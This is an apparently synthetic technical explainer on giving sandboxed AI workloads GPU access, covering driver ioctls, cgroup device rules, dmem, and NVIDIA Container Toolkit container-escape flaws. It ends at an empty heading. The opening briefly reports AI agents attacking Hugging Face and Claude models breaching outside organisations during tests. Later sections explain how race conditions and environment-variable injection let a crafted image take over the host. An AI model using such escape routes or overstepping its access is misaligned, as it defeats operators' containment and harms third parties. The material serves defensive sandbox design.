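# How sandboxed AI workloads are given access to GPUs

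## How a program reaches a GPU and what a sandbox must control

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that runs the same code on many data items at once, so it is usually used to train and run AI models. According to NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, every application that uses CUDA, the company's programming interface, starts on the CPU, the machine's general-purpose processor. The code on the CPU copies data to the GPU, starts work there and waits for it to finish.

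A sandbox confines a program that its operator does not fully trust, usually by limiting its access to files, the network and, above all, system calls, which are requests for the operating-system kernel to do something on the program's behalf. GPUs are hard to fit into this scheme because the program reaches the GPU through a large driver that runs with the kernel's full privileges, and the GPU can read and write main memory without the CPU copying anything. Giving a sandboxed program a GPU therefore opens a possible route out of the sandbox, and the practical question is what controls that route. The host here is the physical machine together with the operating system or hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) that controls its GPUs. NVIDIA's guides use the word more narrowly, for the CPU and its memory. A tenant is a user or workload that shares a machine with others it does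 not trust.

AI workloads make the problem worse because agents, language models that act through software tools, write code and run it before anyone has read it. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, assumes that planted text may manipulate an agent into running malicious commands. Agents run by reputable operators can also cause harm. In the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI described an attack by its own agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the same incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations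 during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

### From the program to the driver

A program that adds two lists of 50,000 numbers is a simple example of GPU work. NVIDIA's *The CUDA Driver API* uses vector addition as its worked example, and *GPU Support*, part of the documentation for Google's gVisor sandbox, shows a run of this size. NVIDIA calls the function that does the adding on the GPU a kernel, but "GPU kernel" is clearer because the function is unrelated to the operating-system kernel. The program launches the GPU kernel as many threads, grouped into blocks, and each thread adds one pair of numbers. With 256 threads per block, the job needs 196 blocks and leaves 176 threads unused. The lists start in main memory, so the numbers must get to the GPU's own directly attached memory, called device memory, and the sums must come back.

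The GPU driver has two parts. A user-space driver, which is a library inside the program's own process, handles most requests and forwards to a kernel driver only the operations that need operating-system privileges (Yan, Karlin and Grant, 2026, *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*). The library has no more privilege than the program that loaded it, and a hostile program can bypass it and write its own requests. Yan and colleagues did something similar for their measurements when they bypassed CUDA and wrote their own commands into the GPU's buffers. Because a hostile program can avoid any check in the library, a sandbox must rely on checks in the kernel driver, in the hardware, or in whatever it puts in front of them.

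The program first reaches the kernel driver through device files, which connect to a driver rather than to stored data. gVisor's design proposal *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023) lists three that a CUDA program needs: `/dev/nvidiactl` for general control of the driver, `/dev/nvidia0` for the first GPU (further GPUs count up from there), and `/dev/nvidia-uvm` for unified memory, which the CPU and GPU can both use. After opening these files, the program sends ioctls, which are system calls that carry device-specific commands through an open device file, usually with a block of parameters.

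A program can request more than the short list of ioctls suggests. NVIDIA's driver passes most ioctls to a subsystem called the resource manager, in which programs create objects and refer to them by number. One ioctl creates objects of many classes, and another carries a second level of commands. By default, the driver rejects attempts to use objects through one opening of `/dev/nvidiactl` if they belong to another opening. This separates programs from each other, but only the driver's code enforces it.

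Next the program creates a GPU context, which NVIDIA compares to a CPU process. The context holds the program's GPU resources, and the system frees them when the context ends. Each context also has its own address space, so the same pointer value refers to different memory locations in different contexts. In hardware, a runnable context is a channel. The channel's record includes its position in the command queue and the state used to translate the addresses in its code into physical ones.

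The last preparation is to map memory, which makes a stretch of device memory or a device register appear at an ordinary address inside the program. gVisor breaks this into three steps. The program opens a device file to get a new descriptor, sends an ioctl through its existing `/dev/nvidiactl` descriptor to attach the mapping's details to the new one, and calls `mmap`, the standard Linux mapping call, on the new descriptor. It can then read and write at that address with ordinary CPU instructions. Application data generally travels this way rather than through ioctls.

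### Submitting work, and what the GPU does with main memory

With the mappings in place, the program can copy its lists and launch the GPU kernel. The user-space driver writes the commands into a buffer, adds an entry with the buffer's address and length to a queue, and then writes the channel's number to a GPU register called the doorbell. The GPU fetches the entry, reads the commands and passes them to its compute or copy engines. The program waits until an engine writes an agreed value to an agreed address, which signals that the work is complete. On the NVIDIA A40 machine that Yan and colleagues studied, the command buffer was in main memory, so even the simplest launch began with the GPU reading main memory on its own.

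That reading is an example of direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes main memory without the CPU copying the data. The lists also move by DMA. The A40's driver packed transfers under 24 KiB into the command stream. For transfers of 24 KiB or more, it supplied only a source and a destination, and a dedicated copy engine moved the data. At four bytes per number, each list is about 195 KiB, well above that threshold.

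A program rings the doorbell by writing to a mapped register, which doesn't require a system call. Once the kernel driver has mapped the register, the program can submit work without it. NVIDIA designed the path this way for speed, but a sandbox that inspects system calls can't see these submissions. To observe them, Yan and colleagues had to modify the kernel driver and set a CPU debug register to halt the program at every write to the doorbell, because reading the queues at intervals would have missed some. Even then, one write can submit a lot of work. When they bundled a chain of 2,000 GPU kernels into a single launch, the driver in CUDA 13.0 wrote to the doorbell once, and the CPU's share of the job took 5.9 microseconds.

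A sandbox thus exerts most of its control before the work starts, when the program opens device files, sends ioctls and sets up mappings. After that, the hardware enforces the limits. For main memory, the important limit is the IOMMU, a unit that sits between devices and memory. *Dynamic DMA mapping Guide*, by Miller, Henderson and Jelinek, describes three addresses for one buffer. The kernel uses a virtual address X, which the CPU translates into a physical address Y. A device does not go through the CPU's translation, so the driver gives it a third address, Z, which the IOMMU translates into Y. Some simple systems skip this step, and the device uses physical addresses directly.

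IOMMUs often provided only address translation at first, and isolation came later. An IOMMU can isolate a device by refusing it access to any address the host has not mapped for it. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* page calls DMA "by far the most critical aspect for maintaining a secure environment", because a device with unrestricted access to memory endangers the whole system.

The IOMMU has two important limits for GPUs. First, it normally isolates whole devices, or sometimes groups of devices, so it doesn't separate the memory of two programs sharing one GPU. The GPU's own address translation does that. Second, it enforces its mappings whether or not they are correct. When a program offers some of its own memory for GPU use, the kernel driver looks up the physical pages behind the address and pins them, which keeps the operating system from moving or reusing them while the GPU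 may still access them. If the driver tracks those pages incorrectly, the IOMMU will not necessarily block the GPU from accessing the wrong memory.

Some of the driver's work has also moved from the CPU to GPU firmware, which is software that runs on a control processor inside the GPU. On NVIDIA's Turing and later generations, this processor, called the GPU System Processor, handles initialisation and management tasks by default, according to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*. NVIDIA's note on the firmware files, reproduced in Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*, describes the resource manager as split between the CPU and this processor. An ioctl that gets past the kernel driver may therefore reach privileged code on the GPU, where the operating system's usual defences do not apply.

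### Three kinds of sandbox, and where the driver runs

A container is a set of ordinary processes to which the host's kernel gives a restricted view of files, processes and network. All the containers on a machine share that kernel, so a bug in it exposes every one of them, as *Tracekit Box* (2026), a paper on sandboxes for AI agents, points out. The same is true of the GPU driver, because its kernel half runs in the host's kernel. The container tooling mounts the matching user-space libraries inside the container, and once a program there has the device files open, its ioctls go straight to the host's driver. In 2023 the gVisor project observed that NVIDIA was publishing driver vulnerabilities in fairly large batches every three or four months.

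A user-space kernel sits between the sandboxed program and the host's kernel. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) describes how gVisor gives each container its own instance of a process called the Sentry, which reimplements much of Linux and answers the container's system calls itself. The Sentry can make only a restricted set of calls to the host's kernel. This protects well against flaws in Linux at large, and it can add little delay. *Caging the Agents* reports a delay of 2 to 5 milliseconds per new network connection, compared with 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for a reply from the model. But those agents call models that run elsewhere, so they do not need a GPU for that work. For code that trains or runs a model inside the sandbox, gVisor offers less protection because it does not reimplement NVIDIA's driver. The driver stays in the host's kernel, and the Sentry copies each supported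 ioctl and reissues it there. The gVisor project acknowledges that although gVisor blocks driver calls it does not support, a flaw behind a call it forwards remains reachable, and that it does not validate DMA buffers.

A virtual machine gives the workload its own kernel on virtual hardware. To reach the host, an attacker has to break out of the virtual machine monitor, the program that provides that hardware. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for AI coding agents, bases its argument on this barrier. It notes that Amazon runs its Lambda and Fargate services on Firecracker, a monitor for small, stripped-down virtual machines, and that commercial agent sandboxes such as E2B also use it. If the operator assigns a whole GPU to the virtual machine (passthrough), the host's driver releases the device and the guest, the system inside the virtual machine, loads the driver it would use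 on bare metal. A bug in the driver then endangers the guest's kernel rather than the host's. However, untrusted code now programs a DMA-capable device directly, so the host depends on the IOMMU for protection that its own driver used to provide. Sharing one GPU among several virtual machines instead requires something outside the guests to divide it.

For ordinary code, a virtual machine is a stronger boundary than a container, and *SideKernel* treats this as settled. The paper also warns against ranking every sandbox by type, because a sandbox's security depends on the attacker being considered and on how well the sandbox is built. That warning matters more with a GPU attached, because gVisor and plain containers both leave the driver in the host's kernel, and a virtual machine with passthrough is only as secure as its IOMMU configuration.

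### Who needs protection from whom

The discussion so far has been about protecting the host from the workload. This is often confused with protecting tenants from each other and protecting a workload from its host, which need different mechanisms. Device permissions, filters on driver calls and the IOMMU protect the host. To keep tenants apart on GPUs, operators use separate contexts, hardware partitions or a whole device for each tenant. None of these mechanisms protects a workload from its host.

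gVisor shows how the protection of the host and the separation of tenants come apart. gVisor's *Security Model* makes it the primary goal to reduce attacks through the host's system interface. The proposal for GPU support, by contrast, lists extra isolation between GPU workloads among its non-goals and leaves that to the driver and the hardware. Nor is the gap peculiar to GPUs. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* is about information that leaks between containers, and between virtual machines, through the page cache, the copy of file data that a kernel keeps in memory. Every gVisor container has its own Sentry, yet two of them may still read the same host-backed file, because gVisor does not necessarily make private copies.

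Isolation between tenants on a GPU can also be partial. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, which lets several processes share a GPU, provides memory protection but not error isolation. One process cannot read another's data, but its faults may still crash the other. The gVisor proposal cites this as a reason to doubt that sandboxed containers should have access to the service. The IOMMU does help to separate tenants in one case, when each has a whole GPU in its own virtual machine, because it stops each tenant's GPU from accessing the other's main memory.

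The controls described above do not protect a workload from a dishonest or compromised host, which can bypass them all because it loads the kernel driver and sets up the IOMMU. For example, in a performance study, Yan and colleagues altered the host's driver and read every command that a program submitted to its GPU, while NVIDIA's user-space driver ran as usual. Protecting a workload from the host requires a trusted execution environment, hardware that keeps even the machine's owner from reading or altering the workload, and this protection has to extend to the GPU. NVIDIA specifies that its version, Confidential Computing, works only with its open-source kernel modules.

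## The cgroup device controller

A program has to open a device file before it can send ioctls to the GPU driver, so an operator can first restrict who may open which files. Ordinary file permissions depend on the user account, and processes in a container often run as root. Linux therefore also checks the process's control group, or cgroup, which is a set of processes that the kernel limits and accounts for together. Cgroups form a tree, and a container or batch job usually gets its own. The device controller decides which device files the processes in a cgroup may open.

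Linux identifies a device by its type (character or block), a major number, which normally selects the driver, and a minor number, which selects one of that driver's devices. GPUs are character devices. The controller checks the type and numbers, not the file name, so a process gains no extra access by creating a second file for the same GPU under another name.

### Allow and deny lists in cgroup v1

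In cgroup v1, the older version, each rule has four fields: type, major number, minor number and access (*Device Whitelist Controller*, Linux kernel documentation). Access is any combination of `r` (read), `w` (write) and `m` (create a device file, from the system call `mknod`). An asterisk stands for any number, so `c 195:* rw` covers reading and writing every character device with major number 195. The top cgroup starts with full access to every device, and each new cgroup copies its parent's rules. Administrators then change the rules by writing to one control file to allow access and another to deny it.

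The Linux kernel's *device_cgroup.c* implements these files by keeping a default and a list of exceptions for each cgroup. If the default is to allow, the exceptions are denials, and a request fails if it overlaps with any of them. If the default is to deny, the exceptions are permissions, and one of them must cover the whole request. For example, a request to open a GPU for both reading and writing fails if the default is to deny and the only exception for that GPU permits just reading. It also fails if the default is to allow and an exception denies just writing.

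A child cgroup can't have more access than its parent. The kernel refuses a new permission that the parent lacks, and it passes a new denial down to every descendant. Changing the rules requires `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, a broad administrative privilege. Creating device files requires a different privilege, so an operator can let a container create them without letting it edit its own rules. The file that lists the rules can mislead an auditor, because when the default is to allow, it shows one line granting access to all devices and omits the denials.

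### An eBPF program in cgroup v2

Cgroup v2 uses an eBPF program in place of these lists. According to *cgroup v2* in the Linux kernel documentation, the device controller has no control files, and whoever manages the cgroup, usually a container runtime or a job scheduler, attaches the program. eBPF programs are small programs that run inside the kernel, which first verifies that they will finish and cannot crash it. When a process in the cgroup tries to open or create a device file, the kernel runs the attached program. If the program returns 0, the attempt fails with a permission error. Any other value allows it.

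The eBPF program receives only three 32-bit numbers as input, according to eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_CGROUP_DEVICE*. The first holds the device type in its lower half (1 for block, 2 for character) and the requested access in its upper half (1 for creating, 2 for reading, 4 for writing, added together). The other two are the device's major and minor numbers. When a CUDA program opens `/dev/nvidia0` for reading and writing, the eBPF program therefore receives type 2, access 6 and the GPU's major and minor numbers.

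Several programs can apply to the same process because a cgroup inherits programs from its ancestors. The rules for combining them come from a patch series, Starovoitov's *bpf* (2017). By default, a program attached to a cgroup blocks other programs from being attached further down the tree. With the "override" flag, a program attached lower down replaces it. With the "multi" flag, both run, the child's before the parent's. The kernel runs every applicable program, even after one returns 0, and combines the results with a logical AND that starts at 1, so a single 0 denies access.

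With the multi flag, therefore, a child cgroup in v2 can narrow its parent's access but not widen it, as in v1. containerd, a widely used container runtime, attaches its device filter this way in *ebpf.go*. So a tool can't give a running container a GPU by attaching a second, more permissive program, and must instead replace the program that blocks access.

The kernel allows device access when no eBPF program is attached. Ugedal found in *device_cgroup* that, starting with Linux 5.5, kernels built without the v1 device controller also skipped the eBPF filter, so every process could open every device regardless of the filter's rules. Ugedal's patch made the check run whenever either the v1 controller or the eBPF filter is present.

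### A Slurm job with one GPU out of four

Slurm, a job scheduler common on research clusters, uses an eBPF program to give each job its GPUs. Paipuri (2024), in *GPU devices mapping with job's cgroup in cgroups v2 using eBPF*, printed the one that applied to a job on a machine with four GPUs. It has 28 instructions. They compare the major number with `0xc3`, which is hexadecimal for 195 (12 × 16 + 3), the number of NVIDIA's GPU devices, and amount to this:

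| Type | Major | Minor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| character | 195 | 0 | deny |
| character | 195 | 1 | deny |
| character | 195 | 2 | deny |
| character | 195 | 3 | allow |
| anything else | any | any | allow |

The job gets GPU 3 because the program denies access to the other three GPUs. The line that allows GPU 3 is redundant, since the last line would have allowed it anyway. The program copies the access type into a register but never tests it, so each denial covers reading, writing and creating.

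This check allows access to any device it doesn't match, including the machine's disks. That can be reasonable for a cluster whose jobs run under ordinary user accounts, because file permissions still protect the disks and the eBPF program only has to stop jobs from using each other's GPUs. It would be a poor rule for a container whose processes run as root.

Unlike Slurm, container runtimes deny every device by default, then allow a short list of harmless ones and whatever the container's configuration requests. The sample program in eBPF Docs also denies by default, allowing only `/dev/zero` and `/dev/urandom`, which supply zeros and random numbers. If a runtime's rules omit a GPU, the container can't use it, whereas a GPU omitted from Slurm's program would be accessible to every job under that program.

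Paipuri printed the program to find out which job had which GPU. In cgroup v1, a file contained this information. In v2, he had to read it from the program's instructions, because the program stored its device numbers there rather than in a separate table that a tool could query. A listing of inherited programs showed that this one applied to the job, but he could not find the cgroup Slurm had attached it to.

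### The files a CUDA program needs

For a CUDA program, the rules must allow at least the first three files in this table.

| Device file | Purpose | Shared by all GPU users? |
|---|---|---|
| `/dev/nvidia0`, `/dev/nvidia1`, ... | one GPU each | no |
| `/dev/nvidiactl` | general control of the driver | yes |
| `/dev/nvidia-uvm` | unified memory | yes |
| `/dev/nvidia-uvm-tools` | tools that observe unified memory | yes |
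| `/dev/nvidia-modeset` | display settings | yes |

In practice, people pass the last two along with the others, as in a workaround quoted in *nvidia-smi gives an error inside of a docker container*. A GPU divided with MIG adds capability files for its partitions. Some programs need fewer than the first three. NVIDIA's status tool, `nvidia-smi`, runs no CUDA code, and in the forum thread *CUDA in Docker gives "Failed to initialize NVML"*, a user whose container could not reach its GPU got `nvidia-smi` working by naming only `/dev/nvidiactl` and `/dev/nvidia0` on the command line.

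The shared files limit what the device controller can achieve. An operator can withhold `/dev/nvidia1` from a tenant who should use only the first GPU, but every tenant who uses a GPU needs `/dev/nvidiactl`. All GPU tenants on a host can therefore send ioctls to the same control interface of the same kernel driver, and the driver has to isolate the tenants from one another.

### After the file is open

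Neither version of the controller checks ioctls against its rules. Once a process has opened `/dev/nvidiactl`, the controller can't distinguish a harmless query from a request that exploits a driver bug. It also doesn't track how much work a program submits, so a job that is allowed to open a GPU can keep it busy all day.

Changing the rules has no effect on files that are already open. The v1 documentation describes the controller as restricting the opening and creation of device files. When an administrator adds a denial, the Linux kernel code edits the lists of the cgroup and its descendants, but does not find or close open files. The v2 check also runs when a file is opened or created, so a new eBPF program affects only later attempts. A process that opened the GPU earlier keeps its descriptor and memory mappings and can continue submitting work through them, so the operator has to end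 the process to take the GPU back.

When a process opens a device, the kernel checks the rules of that process's cgroup. If the process then passes the open file descriptor to a process in a stricter cgroup, the second process can use it without a new check. Sandboxes can use this to let a trusted helper open the GPU for a workload, but it also means that a process may have GPU access even if its own cgroup's rules deny it.

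### Why reloading systemd cut containers off

Rules can also change unintentionally. Containers have lost access to their GPUs after an administrator ran `systemctl daemon-reload`, a routine command that makes systemd, the service manager on most Linux systems, reread its configuration. Programs in the containers then reported "Failed to initialize NVML: Unknown Error". NVML is the library that `nvidia-smi` uses.

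NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting* attributes the fault to two components that both edit the container's rules. The low-level runtime, usually runc, sets up the container and its cgroup. In NVIDIA's older method, a separate hook then adds access to the GPU, but runc has no record of the addition. Any later update to the container, such as a new memory limit, may restore runc's version of the rules, which don't include access to the GPU. Where systemd manages the cgroups, reloading it counts as such an update.

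An earlier NVIDIA notice describes a related cause. Some versions of runc required a symbolic link under `/dev/char` for each device, but NVIDIA's driver did not create these links. As a result, containers could lose a GPU even when the user had explicitly requested its device files. Newer drivers create the links, and newer versions of runc no longer have the problem.

The error message fits the rule about open files. The failure occurs during initialisation, when the library opens the device files, so a program that had opened them before the reload should have been able to continue. NVIDIA's remedy is still to delete the container and start it again.

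To prevent the fault, operators can stop Docker from using systemd to manage cgroups, although explicit updates will still remove the GPU. They can also name each device file when they start the container, or use the Container Device Interface (CDI), a file format that lists the devices a container needs. The last two methods put the GPU into the configuration that runc holds, so an update restores access instead of removing it. The fault caused lost work but no data leaks, because the default-deny rules correctly blocked a device that was missing from the list.

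### A proposal to filter ioctls

In October 2020 Ho, an AMD engineer, proposed extending the eBPF check from opening a device file to each ioctl sent through it. *Add BPF_PROG_TYPE_CGROUP_IOCTL* (Ho, 2020) put a check immediately before the call into the device driver. The attached eBPF program would receive the open file, the command number and the argument, and could block the call. Ho mainly wanted to share GPUs more finely among containers, and security was only an indirect concern. For example, one eBPF program could add up a container's use of a resource, and another could block further ioctls once the total passed a threshold.

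Alexei Starovoitov, an eBPF maintainer, told Ho that a general ioctl check was too broad for this. An open file contains little information about a GPU's memory or compute units. He suggested a check inside AMD's driver, after the driver has copied the ioctl's arguments into the kernel.

Daniel Vetter, a graphics developer at Intel, raised a more basic objection. An ioctl's argument is often only the address of data in the program's own memory, which a filter outside the driver would read before the driver read it again. Another thread of the program could change the data between the two reads, so the driver could carry out a request that the filter had not approved. Vetter called such inspection "fundamentally racy". He also expected filters to go out of date, because existing filters would not cover new ways to submit work that a driver later added.

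The race is a serious obstacle to using Ho's design as a security boundary, but it doesn't rule out all ioctl filtering. A filter can avoid the race by copying the arguments once and giving the driver only that copy, which is how gVisor's Sentry handles supported driver calls. Vetter's point about upkeep applies to any such filter.

The rest of the argument was about who should define a share of a GPU. Ho wanted each operator to be free to write a policy in eBPF, since GPUs differ so much between vendors. Vetter wanted one interface for all GPUs that would let an operator request half a GPU for each of two containers. They had not agreed by May 2021. Linux did not adopt the program type, and the kernel's patch tracker lists the proposal as "Not Applicable".

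### Limiting GPU memory with dmem

Linux later gained a common interface for one part of a GPU, its memory. In *dmem cgroup, v2*, Ripard (2025) submitted a controller called dmem that limits how much device memory a cgroup can use. It entered the main kernel with the graphics updates of January 2025 (*History log of /linux/Documentation/core-api/cgroup.rst*).

Unlike the v2 device controller, dmem has ordinary control files. `dmem.max` sets a limit in bytes for each memory region, while `dmem.min` and `dmem.low` protect a cgroup's share when others need space. Other files show current use, peak use and total capacity. In an example from the Linux kernel documentation, an Intel GPU has about 7.9 GiB of memory, and one cgroup has a limit of 1 GiB and is using about 12 MiB.

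A dmem limit works only if the GPU's driver reports its allocations to dmem. Ripard included Intel's xe driver at first but held back a patch for AMD's because that driver's maintainers had not approved it. By July 2026, both xe and AMD's amdgpu supported dmem, according to *Add reclaim to the dmem cgroup controller* (Hellström, 2026), which does not list NVIDIA's driver as supporting it. Hellström also reported that setting a maximum below a cgroup's current use had failed without an error, so an administrator could wrongly believe that the limit was in force. His patches try to free memory first and return an error if that fails.

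In the version of the device code used by openEuler, a Linux distribution, enabling dmem makes the v1 device controller approve every request. openEuler added dmem to an older kernel, and *Introduce dmem cgroup* lists among its changes that dmem reuses the v1 controller's internal slot to keep the kernel's binary interface stable. eBPF filters still run, but if an operator enabled dmem to limit GPU memory, v1 rules would no longer keep tenants off each other's GPUs.

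## Injecting a GPU into a container

A CUDA program in a container needs NVIDIA's user-space driver libraries as well as permission to open the GPU's device files. The libraries have to match the kernel driver on the host, but whoever builds a container image, the package of files a container starts from, can't know which driver the host will run. Images therefore usually leave these libraries out, and software on the host adds them as each container starts.

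The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, a set of open-source libraries and tools, gives containers access to NVIDIA GPUs. Wiz, a cloud-security company, reports that AI service vendors and companies running AI models use it widely. The toolkit runs as root on the host, but it has to operate on a file system whose contents the image's author chose.

The matching rule has one exception, called CUDA forward compatibility. kidbomb's *NVIDIA Container Escape CVE 2025-23266 (aka NVIDIAEscape)* explains that an image built with a newer version of CUDA can run on a slightly older host driver if certain compatibility libraries are present. Researchers found all three vulnerabilities described below in code that supports this feature.

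### The older method, step by step

In the older method, which NVIDIA now calls legacy mode, the toolkit adds the GPU while runc is partway through creating the container:

1. When an administrator installs the toolkit, it changes Docker's configuration so that Docker starts containers through a program called `nvidia-container-runtime`.
2. A user starts a container. Docker writes a description of it in a standard JSON format, including the program to run, its environment variables and its mounts.
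3. `nvidia-container-runtime` adds a hook to the description and passes it to runc. A hook is a program that the runtime runs at a fixed point in a container's life.
4. runc sets up the container's restricted view of the system and its cgroup, then runs the hook as a process on the host.
5. The hook calls `nvidia-container-cli`, which mounts the device files, driver libraries and NVIDIA's tools into the container's file system.
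6. runc finishes the set-up, applies the remaining security restrictions and starts the container's own program.

The fifth step is the risky one because a privileged host process follows paths through a directory tree that an attacker may have written. None of the tenant's code has run yet, but the image's files are in place and many of the container's restrictions are not. Some of the paths may be symbolic links, which redirect to another path, and a link that looks harmless from inside the container can lead somewhere else when a host process follows it. The toolkit must ensure that every path it uses stays inside the container.

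### Declaring the device with CDI

NVIDIA describes CDI as a vendor-agnostic mechanism. A CDI specification is a file that lists the changes a container needs in order to use a device. The container engine reads the file and merges the changes into the container's description before runc sees it. This shortened entry describes one GPU:

```yaml
cdiVersion: "0.6.0"
kind: nvidia.com/gpu
devices:
  - name: "0"
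    containerEdits:
      deviceNodes:
        - path: /dev/nvidia0
containerEdits:
  deviceNodes:
    - path: /dev/nvidiactl
    - path: /dev/nvidia-uvm
  mounts:
    - hostPath: /usr/lib/x86_64-linux-gnu/libcuda.so.575.64.03
      containerPath: /usr/lib/x86_64-linux-gnu/libcuda.so.575.64.03
      options: [ro, nosuid, nodev, bind]
  hooks:
    - hookName: createContainer
      path: /usr/bin/nvidia-cdi-hook
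      args: [nvidia-cdi-hook, update-ldcache, --folder, /usr/lib/x86_64-linux-gnu]
      env: [NVIDIA_CTK_DEBUG=false]
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `cdiVersion` | the version of the file format |
| `kind` | the vendor and class of device |
| `devices`, `name` | the devices on offer; a user requests this one as `nvidia.com/gpu=0` |
| `containerEdits` | changes to the container, either for one device or, at the top level, for any device in the file |
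| `deviceNodes` | device files to create in the container and allow in its device rules |
| `mounts` | host files to make visible in the container, here one driver library, read-only |
| `hooks` | programs to run on the host: when to run them, where they are, and their arguments and environment variables |

A real specification lists many more libraries. An administrator can read it to see what a container will get, which is difficult with a hook that decides at run time. However, CDI still uses hooks. The `update-ldcache` hook above rebuilds the container's index of shared libraries so that programs can find the new ones, which requires working on the image's files.

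According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, the toolkit has used CDI by default since version 1.18.0, generating a specification as each container starts. NVIDIA deprecated legacy mode in the same release but still supports it. The code that handles GPU requests can also fail without an attacker. In version 1.18.2, NVIDIA fixed a bug that gave a container every GPU on the machine when its settings specified none.

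### Three ways out through the set-up code

To exploit any of these vulnerabilities, an attacker had to get a host with an affected toolkit to run an image the attacker controlled. AWS's *ALASNVIDIA-2025-008* (2025), an advisory for Amazon's version of Linux, covers the first. Yupeng (2025) announced the second on a public mailing list in *CVE-2025-23359*. CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025), from the security team of France's research network, reproduces NVIDIA's bulletin on the third. The scores use CVSS, a severity scale from 0 to 10.

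| Vulnerability | Root cause | Affected toolkit versions | Severity | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | race between check and use | 1.16.1 and earlier | Important (AWS), critical (Wiz) | 1.16.2 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | bypass of the first fix | 1.0.0 to 1.17.3 | 8.3 | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | privileged hook influenced by the image | 1.17.7 and earlier | 9.0, Critical | 1.17.8 |

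CVE-2024-0132 arose from how legacy mode mounted compatibility libraries found in the image into the container's main library directory. It first checked that every path resolved to a location inside the container, then carried out the mounts one at a time without checking again. An early mount could change where a later path led, so a path that passed the check could lead to the host by the time the toolkit used it. Vetter objected to filtering ioctls outside the driver because of the same type of race.

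Wiz used the flaw to mount the host's entire file system inside a container. The mount was read-only, but that doesn't stop a program from connecting to the host's services, and the researchers then took full control of the host through Docker. They found that the flaw was exploitable on several cloud providers. In some cases, an attacker could have taken over an entire cluster shared by several tenants.

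gVisor was also vulnerable. Wiz confirmed that host files could appear inside a gVisor container, although the final step to full control needed adjustment on some Linux distributions. The Sentry had nothing to intercept, because a host process made the mounts before the sandboxed program started.

NVIDIA's first fix restricted mounts whose source was a symbolic link. Yupeng reported that an attacker could bypass the restriction with shared volumes and another race condition, a vulnerability now tracked as CVE-2025-23359. NVIDIA responded by no longer mounting the image's compatibility libraries by default. An administrator can turn the mounts back on, but Wiz advises against doing so in production.

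Turning the mounts off also removed automatic forward compatibility. *Add CUDA forward compatibility hook* (Lezar, 2025) restored it in version 1.17.5 with a hook that compares the image's compatibility libraries with the host's driver. If the libraries are newer, the hook writes a configuration file in the container so that programs find them first. As Lezar noted, the hook did no mounting and so avoided the flaws behind the two earlier vulnerabilities, but it had a different weakness.

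The new hook ran as a privileged process on the host. Because its definition set no environment variables, it inherited them from the container image. On Linux, environment variables can determine which libraries a process loads, so an image could make the hook load the image's own code and run it as root on the host. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* reports that an image with a three-line build file was enough. The researchers earned $30,000 for demonstrating the flaw at the Pwn2Own Berlin hacking competition, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*.

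The attack also depended on runc. In *CVE-2025-23266*, kidbomb found that runc, up to version 1.2.6, copied the container's variables into its own environment before starting hooks, which then inherited them. The attack no longer worked with runc 1.3.1. To reproduce it on toolkit 1.17.7 in legacy mode, kidbomb had to select a compatibility setting that was not the default in that version. Upwind, another security vendor, is right that the attack needed several specific conditions, but an operator with an older runc and toolkit 1.17.5 could have met them without doing anything unusual.

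NVIDIA's fix gives each hook an explicit environment containing one harmless variable, as in the `env` line of the CDI entry above, so the hook no longer inherits anything from the image. Operators who could not upgrade could disable the compatibility hook. The same release fixed CVE-2025-23267, in which a crafted image could make the `update-ldcache` hook follow a link. NVIDIA scored that flaw at 8.5 and listed its effects as data tampering and denial of service. *CVE-2025-23267* (liyajie, 2025) warns that it could lead to container escape.

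### Which CDI users were safe

CDI protected its users from the first two vulnerabilities. AWS states that CVE-2024-0132 does not affect systems that use CDI, and Wiz explains that CDI bypasses the vulnerable code. A CDI specification names libraries on the host, so the toolkit does not need to search the image for files to mount. Podman, a container engine with built-in CDI support, was unaffected for this reason. Yupeng also recommended CDI as protection against CVE-2025-23359.

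The published advice on CVE-2025-23266 is hard to interpret. NVIDIA's bulletin qualifies its list of affected versions with the phrase "CDI mode only for versions prior to 1.17.5". Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23266* treats CDI as safe in later versions and exempts RHEL AI because that product uses CDI with a toolkit newer than 1.17.5 and does not rely on the compatibility hook. But Lezar added that hook in 1.17.5 and also included it in generated CDI specifications, which is hard to reconcile with a general exemption for CDI from that version on.

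The phrase can also mean that only CDI mode was vulnerable before 1.17.5. This reading fits the toolkit's design better, because legacy mode originally used an earlier type of hook that, according to Wiz, did not inherit the image's variables, while CDI already used the type that did. It also fits NVIDIA's fix, which covered `update-ldcache` as well as the new compatibility hook. However, NVIDIA's suggested workaround counts against it, because the workaround disables only the compatibility hook, which those older versions did not have. RHEL AI may well be safe if its specifications omit the hook, but operators should not assume that CDI by itself protected versions 1.17.5 to 1.17.7.

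A vulnerability from 2026 is another reason for caution. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), a copy of the public record dated 1 July, describes another race between check and use. The flaw affects every toolkit version up to 1.19.0, has a severity score of 8.5 and could let an attacker run code and gain privileges. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists 1.19.1 as the fixed version. Neither notice exempts CDI, which was the default in some of the affected releases. The notices do not identify the faulty component, so it may or may not be a CDI hook.

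Huntr's bug-bounty page *nvidia / nvidia-container-toolkit* lists two reports from May 2026 whose titles allege container escapes through CDI hooks. One is marked as a duplicate and the other is pending, so they are weak evidence of further flaws.

### Whether a container can be the only barrier

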